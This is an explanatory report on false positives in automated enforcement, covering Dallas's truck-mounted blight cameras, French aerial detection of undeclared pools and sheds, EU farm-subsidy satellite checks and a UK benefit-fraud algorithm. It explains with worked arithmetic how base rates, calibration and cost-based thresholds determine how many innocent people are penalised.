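# Ambiguity and false positives in automated enforcement against citizens

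## How a detection becomes a penalty, and where doubt enters

In automated enforcement, public authorities use software to find people who may have broken a rule. Tax offices search aerial photographs for undeclared buildings, benefit agencies compare claims with payroll records, and cities use cameras to detect speeding cars or neglected houses. The software checks far more cases than staff could and flags a small share as possible violations. Some of these flags are wrong. A clerk may notice the mistake and delete the flag, but if nobody does, an innocent person may pay a fine, lose a benefit or have to fight a demolition order.

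An authority has several tools for cases where the evidence is unclear. It can set a threshold, the score above which it takes a given action. It can check the scores for calibration, meaning that about 80% of cases scored at 80% are real violations, and likewise at every other score. It can let the software abstain, returning "no verdict", or defer, passing the case to a human reviewer. The law can assign the burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing or inconclusive. The law can also give citizens contestability, the practical ability to learn of an accusation, see the evidence, respond and have the accusation reversed. Each tool applies at a particular point between the first detection and the penalty.

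### One property in Dallas

Dallas, Texas, runs a system of this kind on its rubbish trucks. The city council approved it on 10 December 2025, and the city called itself the largest in the nation to use the technology in *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (City of Dallas, 2025). The supplier is City Detect of Tuscaloosa, Alabama. It was founded in 2021 and also has cameras on trucks in California, Georgia and South Carolina, according to *Garbage trucks analyze thousands of homes with AI-powered cameras* (DeGeurin, 2026). A memorandum to the council, *Follow-Up Responses to November 17, 2025, Quality of Life, Arts and Culture* (City of Dallas, 2025), gives the cost as an estimated $2,556,000 over three years for 100 cameras, including installation, data services and maintenance. The city can cancel without penalty on ten days' written notice. Testing began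 in April 2026, and the cameras became fully operational over the summer.

The city's 50 camera trucks, which collect brush and bulky waste, photograph properties while moving at 25 to 35 miles an hour, according to *Update on the Use of AI-Powered Camera Technology* (Christian and Gillespie, 2025), a slide briefing by the heads of the city's code compliance and sanitation departments. Each truck has two side-facing cameras that take still photographs from the street. The lenses cannot zoom, and the system blurs faces and licence plates. The city wants a picture of every parcel of land about once a month. Under the older method, inspectors mostly went where somebody had complained, so breaches are now much easier to find, although the code has not changed.

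City Detect's software then analyses the photographs using computer vision, programs that have learned from example images to recognise objects. City Detect configures the software to the city's requirements. The conditions it looks for include high grass, rubbish, tyres, graffiti, boarded windows, collapsing structures, illegal dumping and "bulk trash participation", which presumably means whether a household has put out bulky waste for collection. If the software matches something in a photograph to one of these conditions, it flags the house. A flag marks a person, property or claim as a possible violation; it is not yet a decision. By 1 September 2026, more than 21,000 Dallas properties had at least one flag.

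The flagged property also receives a "blight score" from 1 to 4, with 4 the most severe according to TechSpot, a technology news site. The score measures how bad the condition would be, not how likely it is to exist. A porch that looks collapsed because of a shadow could score 4, while a strip of plainly overgrown grass could score 1. Most image classifiers produce a measure of confidence, and City Detect's may too, but the filters Christian and Gillespie listed for staff were severity, department and district.

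Next, a staff member opens the flag in a web portal, looks at the photograph and decides what to do. The city emphasizes this step, and one of Christian and Gillespie's slides includes the words "NOT automated ticketing" and a promise of a human in the loop for all actions. Popular AI (2026), in *Dallas AI blight score*, objected that the reviewer decides less than it seems, because the software has already determined which houses the reviewer looks at first. By its account, officials at a council briefing in August 2025 discussed concentrating staff on scores of 3 and 4 and using educational notices for scores of 1 and 2. Such a rule would make the line between 2 and 3 a threshold based on severity alone.

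Most flags that lead to any action lead to a letter. Brita Andercheck, the city's chief data officer, explained why to columnist Stephen Goldsmith in Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*. When the code department first proposed the cameras, her team asked how the city would ever have enough officers to examine everything the cameras found. Letters reduce that workload because they get roughly 80% of owners to fix the problem voluntarily, without a visit from an inspector.

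Dallas calls the letter a courtesy notice. About 1,800 had gone out by the start of September. Brown (2026), in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*, reported nearly 4,000 on 18 September. Five days later, Grace L. (2026), in *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns*, reported about 3,700, citing the television station NBC 5 and a city manager's memo. Either the total doubled in three weeks or the first figure was out of date. The city's goal was around 5,200 a year.

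City officials' description of the courtesy notice conflicts with its wording. The city manager, Kimberly Bizor Tolbert, wrote that "a courtesy notice is not a warning or a violation", and the code department told NBC 5 that it requires nothing of the owner. The notice that NBC 5 reviewed contained the words "violations identified", listed a citation among the possible consequences, and asked the owner to "correct the violations promptly to avoid further enforcement action". An owner who received it would reasonably take it as an order. This report uses "enforcement action" more broadly, to mean anything the authority does to a citizen because of a flag, from a mild action such as sending a courtesy notice to a fine, a stopped payment or a demolition order.

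If the condition remains, an inspector can visit and issue a citation, which carries a penalty. The Dallas City Code requires an administrative citation to include the nature, date and location of the violation, the amount of the penalty and the right to a hearing. The owner has 31 days to request that hearing, by mail or in person, according to the City of Dallas' *Civil Citations Contesting*. The city can also sue, with possible civil penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation, according to its *Civil Citations About and Paying*.

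By late September 2026 the city had opened about 300 enforcement cases and issued 57 citations at 34 properties. The 21,000 flagged properties were clustered in the poorer south of the city. Roughly one in six had received a letter, and roughly one in 600 a citation. Those that received no letter were not necessarily flagged in error. Staff may have rejected a flag, left it because it was trivial, or never reached it, and the public figures do not separate these. The default outcome, meaning what happens to the citizen if nobody settles the doubt, changes along the way. A flag that nobody opens leads to nothing. An owner who ignores a letter may face an inspection, and one who ignores a citation for 31 days loses the right to a hearing.

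The programme may not last. Council member Chad West proposed a budget amendment to stop funding the cameras, but agreed to set it aside after, he said, the city manager promised a hearing in December 2026. As of 5 December, there was no public report that the hearing had taken place.

### A wrong flag and a wrongful penalty

Ty Williams, a Dallas real-estate broker, received a courtesy notice for "chimney paint" on a house he owned. In *Garbage Trucks Now Have AI Cameras To Score Your House*, Collins (2026) described the photograph as showing a regular chimney with slight discolouration from age. TechSpot, apparently describing the same chimney, reported a score of 2.

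Whether this was a mistake depends on the city code as much as on the picture. A false positive is a case marked as a violation where there was none. If the code tolerates faded paint, the chimney was a false positive, even if the software recognised the faded paint correctly. The opposite error, a false negative, is a real violation that the system did not mark, such as a chimney about to fall.

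A false positive becomes a wrongful penalty when someone acts on it to the citizen's detriment. If the paint was lawful, and Williams threw the letter away and heard no more, he lost only a few minutes to a false positive. If he instead hired a painter, the error cost him money, although the city never fined him.

The number of false positives can differ widely from the number of wrongful penalties, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a system flags 1,000 cases and 100 of them are false positives. Its precision, the share of flags that are real violations, is 90%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases checked that are real violations. Staff look at the photographs and discard 80 of the 100 false positives, and the city sends letters to the owners in the other 20 cases. At Andercheck's 80% compliance rate, 16 of those owners mow, paint or haul something away although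 they had broken no rule. The other four do nothing, and an inspector visits, clears three and cites one. The system has produced 100 false positives and the city has imposed 17 wrongful penalties, counting the 16 owners' unnecessary work and the one citation.

Innocent owners may well comply less readily than guilty ones, in which case more of them would meet the inspector, who is best placed to clear them. But a city that judged its system by the number of citations overturned on appeal would find one mistake at most. It would record the 16 owners who gave in to a mistaken letter as successes, because Christian and Gillespie gave a higher rate of voluntary compliance as one of the programme's purposes. The 80% figure is evidence that letters get results, but not that the letters were right.

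There is still a fair case for the letters. An afternoon's mowing is a much smaller loss than a fine, and neighbours who complain about dumped tyres usually want the tyres gone, not anyone punished. Cheap, early letters can therefore do less total harm than rare, heavy fines. But this holds only if someone resolves the doubt before the consequences become more serious, and how hard that is depends on where the doubt came from.

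### Where the doubt comes from

Sometimes the image is unclear. French tax officials looking for undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs found that a blue rectangle could be a pool or a tarpaulin. In Dallas the close calls are more likely to involve lawns. The City of Dallas' *Code Compliance* limits grass and weeds to 12 inches. If a photograph 1,920 pixels wide covers 60 feet of frontage, each pixel spans three-eighths of an inch, so 12 inches of grass fills 32 pixels. That is enough to show that a lawn is long, but 11 inches and 13 inches differ by only about five pixels, which is hard to measure when the ground slopes, the kerb hides the base of the grass and the truck is moving at 30 miles an hour. A sharper lens, a second photograph or a better model would all reduce the number of unclear cases.

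Sometimes the image is accurate but the records are missing or do not match it. An undeclared building is identified by comparing a photograph with a register. If a clerk never entered the permit, or filed it under an old plot number, a lawful building appears undeclared, and a clearer photograph only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Ownership records also go out of date. A 2015 local ordinance on the legal publishing site eCode360 lets the city correct a repeat violation within a year of the first notice, at the owner's expense and without a new notice, unless the owner has reported a change of ownership in writing. If nobody reports a sale after the first notice, the buyer could apparently get a bill against the property for the correction even though the warning went to the seller.

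The rule may be vague. In 2025 Huntsville, Alabama, was considering a three-year, $972,200 contract to put City Detect cameras on its rubbish trucks, according to Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight*. Lauren Linder, who is active in two local native-plant groups, and about a dozen others spoke against it at a council meeting on 24 July. She told Axios, in *AI camera proposal raises native lawn worries*, that she worried the system would flag things it should not. Native gardens look "a little wild, a little unkempt". Huntsville's code limits residential lawns to 8 inches, and some native grasses grow to 10 feet.

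Scott Erwin, the city's director of community development, answered that his staff would not cite plants that a homeowner had put in a bedded area and was maintaining. "We're not going to get a ruler out," he said. A mulched patch would count as a bed, but a line of mulch around the entire yard would not, because that would be a way of dodging the ordinance. A whole yard 14 inches tall with a few other plants mixed in would be a violation. This is a sensible reading of the rule, and it makes height nearly irrelevant in disputed cases. Many gardens fall between a tidy mulched bed and a yard with a token border, and two conscientious inspectors could disagree about any of them. Erwin promised that a person would investigate every flag, but that person would still have to decide what counts as maintained.

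A detection can show what someone did without showing whether it was legal. A satellite image can prove that someone cleared a patch of forest but not whether the owner held a permit, which is a persistent difficulty in Brazil's deforestation checks. In Dallas, a heap of branches at the kerb is lawful in some weeks and a violation in others, because households have what the Lake Highlands Advocate, a neighbourhood magazine, calls a "legal Bulky Trash Week". The city's list of things to detect includes both "bulk trash participation" and "illegal dumping", and the same heap could be either, depending on the collection calendar. The cameras are mounted on the trucks that collect the heaps, so many of the piles they photograph are presumably legal.

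It may also be unclear who is responsible for a violation. Dallas makes "homeowners or tenants" responsible for litter and high grass from the kerb to the middle of the alley behind the house, but doesn't specify which of them is responsible in a given house. If a stranger dumps tyres in that alley at night, the photograph accurately shows a real violation, but the household that gets the letter may be the victim, which would make the flag a false positive for that household. The city blurs faces and licence plates in the photographs to protect privacy, but this also removes the details most likely to identify the stranger.

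Better image recognition greatly reduces false positives caused by unclear images but does little about the rest. None of the city's published counts divides doubtful flags by cause, so suppose again, in round numbers, that of 100 false positives, 40 come from unclear images, 15 from bad records, 20 from vague rules, 15 from permissions that no camera can photograph and 10 from naming the wrong person. A new model that halved the image errors would cut the total to 80, and one that never misread a photograph would cut it to 60. If unclear images caused 80 of the 100, a perfect model would leave only 20, and the city would do best to spend its money on image recognition first. An authority that does not know its own mix of causes cannot tell how much a better model would help.

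Better recognition can be of some use even outside the cases it suits best. Software can learn to recognise a mulched border, and monthly photographs of the same bed might show whether anybody is tending it. Matching kerbside heaps against the collection calendar would resolve most of the brush-pile cases, though that requires joining two databases, not better recognition. But better recognition could make things worse for gardens like Linder's, because a detector that misses fewer patches of tall grass will also flag more lawful native gardens. Erwin himself handled those by driving up and letting the gardener explain.

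## How often a flag is wrong

Visiting every doubtful garden is a good way to catch mistakes, but only if there are few enough to visit. A city can estimate the number in advance if it distinguishes three similar-sounding percentages.

The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that the system flags. If a camera passes 1,000 lawful gardens and the software flags 50, the rate is 5%. The false negative rate is the share of real violations that the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations. Someone who receives a letter, or a clerk checking flags, needs to know the precision. Calculating it from the two error rates also requires the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are violations.

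### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose an authority checks N cases and a share b of them are real violations. The system misses a share m of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the compliant cases. It therefore flags N × b × (1 − m) real violations and N × (1 − b) × f compliant cases. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

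When violations are rare and the system misses few of them, there are roughly f/b wrong flags for every right one, where f is the false positive rate and b is the share of cases that are violations. A false positive rate of 5% is therefore very good if half of all cases are violations, but very bad if one in 100 is, because about five flags would then be wrong for every right one.

European farm subsidies are a good test case. The European Union pays farmers on condition that they use their land as declared, for instance by growing the crop they named or leaving permanent grassland unploughed. Inspectors used to visit about 5% of claims for on-the-spot checks (OTSC). In May 2018 a new regulation let member states replace those visits with satellite monitoring of every parcel. Devos, Lemoine and colleagues (2018) wrote *Second discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute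 OTSC* for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, to propose how accurate the monitoring should be.

In their scheme, a "red" finding marks a parcel or farm as non-compliant. They wanted at most 5% of compliant applicants to get a false red. In principle they also wanted to limit missed violations to 5%, but they allowed 10–20% at first because nobody yet had data on how such systems performed.

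This example assumes an invented breach rate of 2%, so 20,000 of one million parcels are in breach. If the system misses 10% of the breaches, it flags 18,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 compliant parcels, or 49,000. In total it flags 67,000 parcels, and 73% of those flags are wrong, although the system has met both of its targets.

The result depends almost entirely on the base rate, as the same calculation with other base rates makes plain:

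| Share of parcels in breach | Real breaches flagged | Compliant parcels flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 49,750 | 92% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 51% | 459,000 | 24,500 | 5% |

Missed violations affect the share of wrong flags much less. If the system missed 20% of violations instead of 10%, that share would rise only from 73% to 75% at a 2% base rate.

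Devos and colleagues wrote that their 5% target meant that fewer than one in 20 "non-compliant farmers should have a cause to appeal". Farmers who really are non-compliant have no cause to appeal, so the phrase must refer to farmers whom the system finds non-compliant. But the 5% is the share of compliant farmers who are wrongly flagged. It would also be the share of flagged farmers who are compliant only if about 51% of parcels were in breach, which would be an extraordinary level of cheating. This mistake is known as the base rate fallacy, and it is easy to make, partly because the matching statement about missed violations is correct. A 10% false negative rate does mean that one in 10 non-compliant applicants goes undetected.

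To keep the promise that no more than one flag in 20 is wrong, the system could flag at most 947 compliant parcels alongside the 18,000 real breaches. Out of 980,000 compliant parcels, that is a false positive rate of just under 0.1%, about a fiftieth of the 5% target.

An error rate of 5% per parcel is a much weaker guarantee to a farmer than 5% per farm. Devos and colleagues defined a false red per applicant, but the system judges many schemes parcel by parcel. If a farm had 20 compliant parcels, each with an independent 5% chance of a false red, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, since the same wet spring affects neighbouring fields, so the true chance would be lower.

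The document was provisional, and the scheme was supposed to warn farmers in time for them to correct problems. Under certain conditions, a farmer could also withdraw a parcel after a red finding without penalty. Many false reds would therefore never have become fines. But a compliant farmer who withdraws a parcel loses the subsidy for it. That loss is itself a wrongful penalty, and it never appears in the appeal statistics because the farmer has no reason to appeal. The 5% target applied to the final findings, after experts had looked at the unclear parcels, so their review was not an additional safeguard.

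### French swimming pools

Authorities rarely publish a false positive rate. The percentages they do publish can measure different things, even when people quote them as "the error rate". The French tax authority's search for undeclared swimming pools has produced at least four such figures.

In France a private pool raises the annual property tax, so owners must declare it. Since 2021 the tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), has used a programme called Foncier innovant (roughly "innovative property tax") to find undeclared pools. *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*, a report by two members of the National Assembly (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025), describes the process. The national mapping institute photographs the whole country from aircraft every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. Algorithms trace the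 outlines of pools and buildings in the photographs, and a program compares the outlines with what owners have declared. A tax official examines every mismatch, and if the official agrees that something is missing, the owner is asked to declare it and is then taxed on it.

The pilot began in autumn 2021 in nine departments, which had about 20% of the taxed pools in mainland France. The first error figure came from the CGT, a union that represents finance staff and feared that the software would replace surveyors. *How French tax authorities are tracking undeclared swimming pools*, an article in the English-language newspaper The Connexion, reported the union's claim that the error was as high as 30% in some cases. The union's national secretary, Frédéric Scalbert, said the software had mistaken farm tarpaulins, groups of solar panels and industrial tanks for pools. It had also measured a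 28-square-metre pool as 56 square metres, which he said could double the owner's property tax. He said the software could also miss a pool completely if the shadow of a tree or the house covered it.

The authority replied that the percentage varied between departments, came from a test phase and was "not at all indicative of the final performance of the tool". It said the tax depended on the area the owner declared or, failing that, on an area a human operator measured from the photograph. At that stage it was sending requests for information, not tax bills, and owners could contest any tax they thought wrong. In ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, another union, Solidaires Finances Publiques, gave a slightly worse figure of three or four mistakes in every 10 pools during the test phase.

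In August 2022 the DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* reported that the authority had found and taxed 20,356 pools, and that more than 94% of owners had confirmed that their pool was taxable. Three years later the authority told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that more than 60% of the automatic detections were false positives. The authority had been right that the union's figure did not predict the final performance, but the final figure was about twice as high.

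The 94% accuracy rate and the 60% error rate can both be true, because the first was measured after officials checked the detections and the second before. If both rates applied to the pilot, officials rejected no real pools and every owner answered, then 20,356 confirmed pools imply about 21,700 letters, of which 1,300 were mistaken, and about 51,000 detections, of which 30,500 were false. Officials would have thrown out about 29,200 of the false detections, or 96%. The 2025 figure may not fit the pilot this neatly, but the estimate suggests how much of the accuracy came from people. It is less clear what the unions' 30–40% measured. It could describe the detections of an earlier version, or those in a few difficult departments.

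The authority accepted the high figure deliberately, telling the two deputies that a setting with fewer false positives would have missed untaxed pools, which would have been unfair to owners who paid. A wrong detection does the owner no harm at this stage, so the choice is easy to defend as long as officials keep rejecting the mistakes. The software may still be good at recognising ordinary houses. If it had examined three million homes, a number invented for illustration, 31,000 false detections would be a false positive rate of about 1%.

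Base rates also help explain why the error rate varied between departments. According to the DGFiP, newly found pools ranged from 2.6% of all taxed pools in the Alpes-Maritimes, on the Riviera, to 12.8% in the rural Ardèche. In the reconstruction above, the software made about 8.5 false detections for every 100 taxed pools. If that rate held everywhere, 40% of the detections in the Ardèche would be wrong, compared with 77% in the Alpes-Maritimes. In practice the rate would vary, since farming areas have more blue tarpaulins.

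Owners' confirmations are decent evidence, better than the compliance rate that Dallas reported for its letters, because people seldom admit to a pool they don't have. Owners in the pilot paid an average of about €480 per newly taxed pool in the first year, including back taxes. But a pool is legally taxable if it can't be moved without demolishing it, whatever its material, and Pirès Beaune and Amiel found that officials often had to consult the owner to decide whether a pool met that test. Some owners of large above-ground pools may have confirmed a tax they did not owe.

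The money raised doesn't show how accurate the flags are, because a wrongly taxed pool brings in as much as a rightly taxed one. It does explain why the programme grew. The pilot raised nearly €10 million. The authority then extended the search to the rest of mainland France, and by June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners. 24matins' *Impôts 2026, l’IA du fisc élargit sa chasse aux abris de jardin* (2026) put the proceeds from pools at €40 million. Pirès Beaune and Amiel put the cost of the whole programme, including the work on buildings, at €35 million.

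The overseas departments had to wait until the end of 2024, partly because many houses there have blue roofs and the algorithm had to learn not to mistake them for pools. The authority is now also looking for pools that the first campaign missed. The first search had years of undeclared pools to find, so they are probably rarer now, which would raise the share of wrong detections even if the software stayed the same. Keeping a list of the tarpaulins and solar panels that officials already rejected would offset some of this.

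### From pools to sheds

Buildings were harder. Jérôme Fournel, then head of the tax authority, called the early experiments "far from conclusive" in The Connexion's *How French tax officials are using AI to track fraud*. He was mainly concerned about the land registry map, the official plan of plots and buildings. He said that copying an outline automatically from a photograph to the map was less accurate than sending surveyors, and that the error rate had to be very low before the authority could try a new function.

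This is a much stricter demand than the one for pools, where the authority accepted that most detections would be wrong. An official can discard a false pool in moments, but a misplaced wall on the official map could mislead everyone who later uses the map. The photographs may also be out of date. In 2023 the deputy Barthès objected, in a written question to the finance ministry titled *Foncier innovant*, that they were at best three years apart. The latest picture may still show a shed that the owner has since pulled down, and it will miss any shed built after it was taken. The ministry accepted the three-year interval and said that satellite images and laser scanning could later make updates more frequent.

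By May 2025 the authority had finished detecting buildings in a first third of the departments and was sending requests to owners. The last third was due in 2026. In slides from October 2025, DGFiP (2025) explained that the software aligns its outlines with the map, checks whether each building is already there, and presents the inconsistencies to officials for analysis. Buildings added this way get a different symbol on the map, so later readers can tell that nobody measured them on the ground.

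In 2026 the authority began targeting garden sheds, verandas and similar structures. It hopes to recover around €100 million and expects to find hundreds of thousands of undeclared works, according to The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*. 24matins reported in November that structures of 10 to 15 square metres were the most exposed. At 25 centimetres per pixel, a 10-square-metre shed covers 160 pixels, while a pool measuring four metres by eight covers 512. Sheds also lack the bright blue colour of a pool.

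Mistakes also become more expensive. The Connexion reported possible fines of €1,200 to €6,000 per square metre for undeclared extensions. At the lowest rate, the fine for a 10-square-metre shed would be €12,000, about 25 times the average first-year bill for a pool in the pilot. The newspaper supposed that years of use had made the tools reliable enough for smaller structures, but gave no error rate for those structures.

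An official must still check each case by hand before the authority acts. International Tax Review's *French tax authority leads way in AI adoption* (2026) reported that Victoire Daher, a senior official, repeated at a tax conference that there was always a human in the loop. The pool results suggest that this check removes most of the errors. It may not do as well with sheds, which are much smaller and harder to identify. The authority could find out by publishing, as it did for pools, the share of detections that officials reject and the share of owners who then confirm.

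### The same error with a worse consequence

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims at high risk of fraud or error. Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. According to press reports collected in *Incident 738* of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation. If those people's claims made up the two-thirds, the algorithm flagged about 300,000 claims in all, about 100,000 of them correctly.

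The British algorithm was only slightly less precise than the French pool detector, at about 33% against under 40%, but its errors had worse consequences for the people flagged. French officials usually dismissed a false pool after checking it on a screen, and the owner never heard of it. In Britain, a false flag led to an investigation of the claim, which the claimant had to go through before anyone established that nothing was wrong. They depended on the benefit for their rent, and the AI Incident Database lists stress to claimants and wasted public money among the results.

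The algorithm had done much better in its pilot, and the press excerpts include no explanation for the drop. The pilot may have covered claims that were more often incorrect. An algorithm that finds 80% of incorrect claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones would be right in two-thirds of its flags if 20% of claims were incorrect, but in only about one-third if 6% were. That drop would look like a software failure even though only the mix of claims had changed. The algorithm may equally have been worse than the pilot suggested, or claimants' circumstances may have shifted. The department would need to know the base rate in both periods to separate these explanations.

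Some official base rates count missing evidence as error. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office, testified that the American government's estimates of improper payments since 2003 total about $2.8 trillion. By law, an agency must include any payment for which it lacks the documents to tell whether the payment was proper. The total also includes underpayments.

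Counting undocumented payments as errors makes sense for auditors, who want to know how much spending nobody can verify. The resulting figure is misleading when used to predict how a detection system will perform. If an agency examines 1,000 payments and finds 30 wrong and 30 undocumented, it reports an error rate of 6%. If the undocumented payments were in fact proper, the real base rate is 3%. With a system that met the JRC's targets of flagging 5% of proper payments and missing 10% of improper ones, the agency would expect 53% of its flags to be right, but only 36% would be.

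### Why 1,800 letters from 21,000 flags gives no error rate

Dallas flagged 21,000 properties and sent 1,800 letters, or about 9% as many letters as flags, but these totals don't show how many flags were wrong. If staff checked every flag and sent a letter for every real violation, about 91% of the flags were wrong. But if they checked only 2,000 flags and sent letters for 1,800 of them, 90% of the flags they checked were correct.

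Dividing the later count of 3,700 letters by the same count of flags gives 18%, about twice the figure from three weeks earlier. The ratio depends mostly on how fast staff work and which flags they choose to open, so the increase doesn't show that the software became more accurate. To calculate precision, the city would have to publish how many flags staff opened and how many they rejected because there was no violation, separately from those they set aside as trivial. Even then, if staff open the most severe flags first, the share of mistakes they find might differ from the share among the remaining flags, so the city should open some flags at random.

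### Counting what the system missed

To estimate the false negative rate, an authority has to check a random sample of cases it has no reason to suspect. Investigating more flags can never reveal missed violations, because they were not flagged. Complaints from neighbours will reveal a few, but only those that somebody can see and cares about.

Devos and colleagues proposed such a check for the farm subsidies. Each week, in each territory of about 200 by 200 kilometres, observers would travel a route with a random starting point and direction and look at 40 to 50 fields or signals along it. Their observations would be used to test and tune the software, not to decide anyone's claim. The weak point is the suggestion to choose fields along the route by "weighted convenience sampling", because fields that are convenient to visit may not resemble the rest.

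Observers checking 45 fields a week for 26 weeks would see 1,170 in one territory. If those fields really were a random sample and 2% were in breach, about 23 would be in breach and 1,147 would be compliant. That is enough to measure the false positive rate well, since if the true rate were 5%, the estimate would normally fall between 3.7% and 6.3%. But 23 breaches are too few to measure the false negative rate well. If the system missed two of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 28%, so the check could not show whether the system had met the 10–20% target. Data from several territories or years would help.

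The sample would also be too small to confirm the stricter rate of 0.1%. Even if observers found no false red among the 1,147 compliant fields, the true rate could still be as high as 0.26%, and at that rate about 12% of flags would be wrong. Visiting a random sample of flagged fields would be quicker. With 400 visits, an authority could measure a 73% share of wrong flags to within about four percentage points. It therefore needs two samples, one of flagged fields to measure precision and a much larger one of unflagged fields to find the violations it missed.

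The burden of random checks depends on the kind of enforcement. Dallas already photographs nearly every property, so staff could look through a few thousand unflagged pictures without the owners knowing, though they would miss anything the camera can't see. For a benefit, a random check means asking a household for its payslips and bank statements, and nearly all the households checked will have done nothing wrong. That burden is a fair objection to random checks. But checking a random sample of 5,000 claims would trouble far fewer innocent people than the 200,000 whom the housing benefit algorithm sent to investigators, and the department would learn how much error there was.

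## Calibration and the threshold for acting

A random sample of claims would also show whether staff can trust a system's scores. Many systems give each case a score between 0 and 100%, and a clerk will naturally read 80% as a four-in-five chance that the person broke the rule. That reading is correct only if the system is calibrated, which means that for every score s, a share s of all the cases with that score are real violations:

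P(violation | score = s) = s

Here P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 2% of farm parcels are in breach, a program that gave every parcel a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to choose which farm to visit. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, described the opposite problem in naive Bayesian classifiers, a common family of programs that tend to rank cases correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 100%. These programs treat each clue as independent, so they count boarded windows, peeling paint and high grass as three separate pieces of evidence, even though the three often occur together because nobody lives in the house. An inspector could still use the ranking to decide where to go first, but the scores would overstate the evidence against the owners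 at the top of the list.

To measure calibration, an authority takes cases whose true status it has established, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with its share of real violations. If 320 of 400 cases that scored about 90% turn out to be violations, the actual rate is 80%, so the scores in that group are about ten points too high. The sample has to include cases that staff would normally leave alone.

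Statisticians often condense the bands into one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each band. This average can hide the gap that matters most. If 9,000 low-scoring cases have a gap of one point, 600 middle-scoring cases a gap of five and 400 high-scoring cases a gap of ten, the average is 1.6 points. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure even though every penalty would come from the band with the ten-point gap.

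Scores that were right in testing can become wrong when the population changes, even if the software stays the same. The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation, so that 90% becomes odds of 9. Elkan proved how to correct a score when only the base rate has changed. Rewritten in odds, his formula is:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

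Suppose developers calibrated a benefits model on claims of which 20% were incorrect, and the department then used it on claims of which 6% were. The base-rate odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.064, so the odds for a claim scored at 90% fall from 9 to about 2.3. That claim is about 70% likely to be incorrect, which means about three in ten people with that score have done nothing wrong, rather than the one in ten the score implies.

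Adjusting for the base rate is easy, but it works only if lawful cases still look like earlier lawful cases, and violations like earlier violations. That was not true of the blue roofs in France's overseas departments, because mainland photographs contained few houses with such roofs, so the adjustment would not have helped.

A system can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a small group, which is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy. Suppose it gives 1,000 claims a 90% chance of being incorrect, and 900 of them are. Only 30 of the 50 claims from seasonal workers are incorrect, so the score overstates the case against them by 30 points. Of the other 950 claims, 870 are incorrect, or 92%, so a check of all 1,000 would not reveal the problem. Testing the group separately may take more cases than an authority has. If it checked ten claims from seasonal workers, it would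 find eight or more incorrect about one time in six, and would then probably conclude that the score was fine.

### What each error costs

Even a perfectly calibrated 80% does not settle whether to act, because that also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a case is a violation. Let c_FP be the cost of acting against someone who broke no rule, and c_FN the cost of leaving a real violation alone. An authority that acts has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and one that does nothing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller, which is the same as:

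p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan derived a more general form of this rule and noted that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money.

If a wrongful fine costs 900 and a missed violation costs 100, the authority should fine only when the probability of a violation is above 900/(900 + 100), or 90%. At 85%, fining has an expected cost of 135 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 85, so the authority should not fine. At 95%, the expected costs are 45 and 95, so it should.

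The right threshold for acting depends only on how harmful it is to punish an innocent person relative to missing an offender. Elkan pointed out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. An authority that keeps this setting treats punishing an innocent person as no worse than missing an offender, perhaps without noticing.

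The English jurist William Blackstone took a very different position in the 1760s, writing that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Blackstone called the ten escapes better, so his threshold would be higher than that.

Scholars still dispute the right ratio, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to explain legal proof with probability. On a common reading, an ordinary civil claim needs a probability above 50% and a criminal conviction needs about 95%. The American standard of "clear and convincing evidence" falls between them, at perhaps 75–80%. Under the formula, a 95% threshold implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a 75–80% threshold implies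 that a wrong finding against someone is three to four times as bad as a wrong finding in their favour.

The number of wrongful punishments and escapes depends on how the suspects' probabilities of guilt are spread, so a threshold of 0.91 does not by itself produce ten escapes for every wrongful punishment. If 1,000 suspects each have a 95% probability of guilt, the authority punishes them all, including about 50 innocent people, and no guilty person escapes. If they each have an 85% probability, it punishes nobody and about 850 guilty people escape.

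The formula also leads to bad decisions if the scores are not calibrated. A claim scored at 90% by the shifted benefits model was only 70% likely to be incorrect. Penalising that claimant has an expected cost of 270, compared with 70 for doing nothing. The Dallas blight score can't be used in the formula because it measures severity, not probability.

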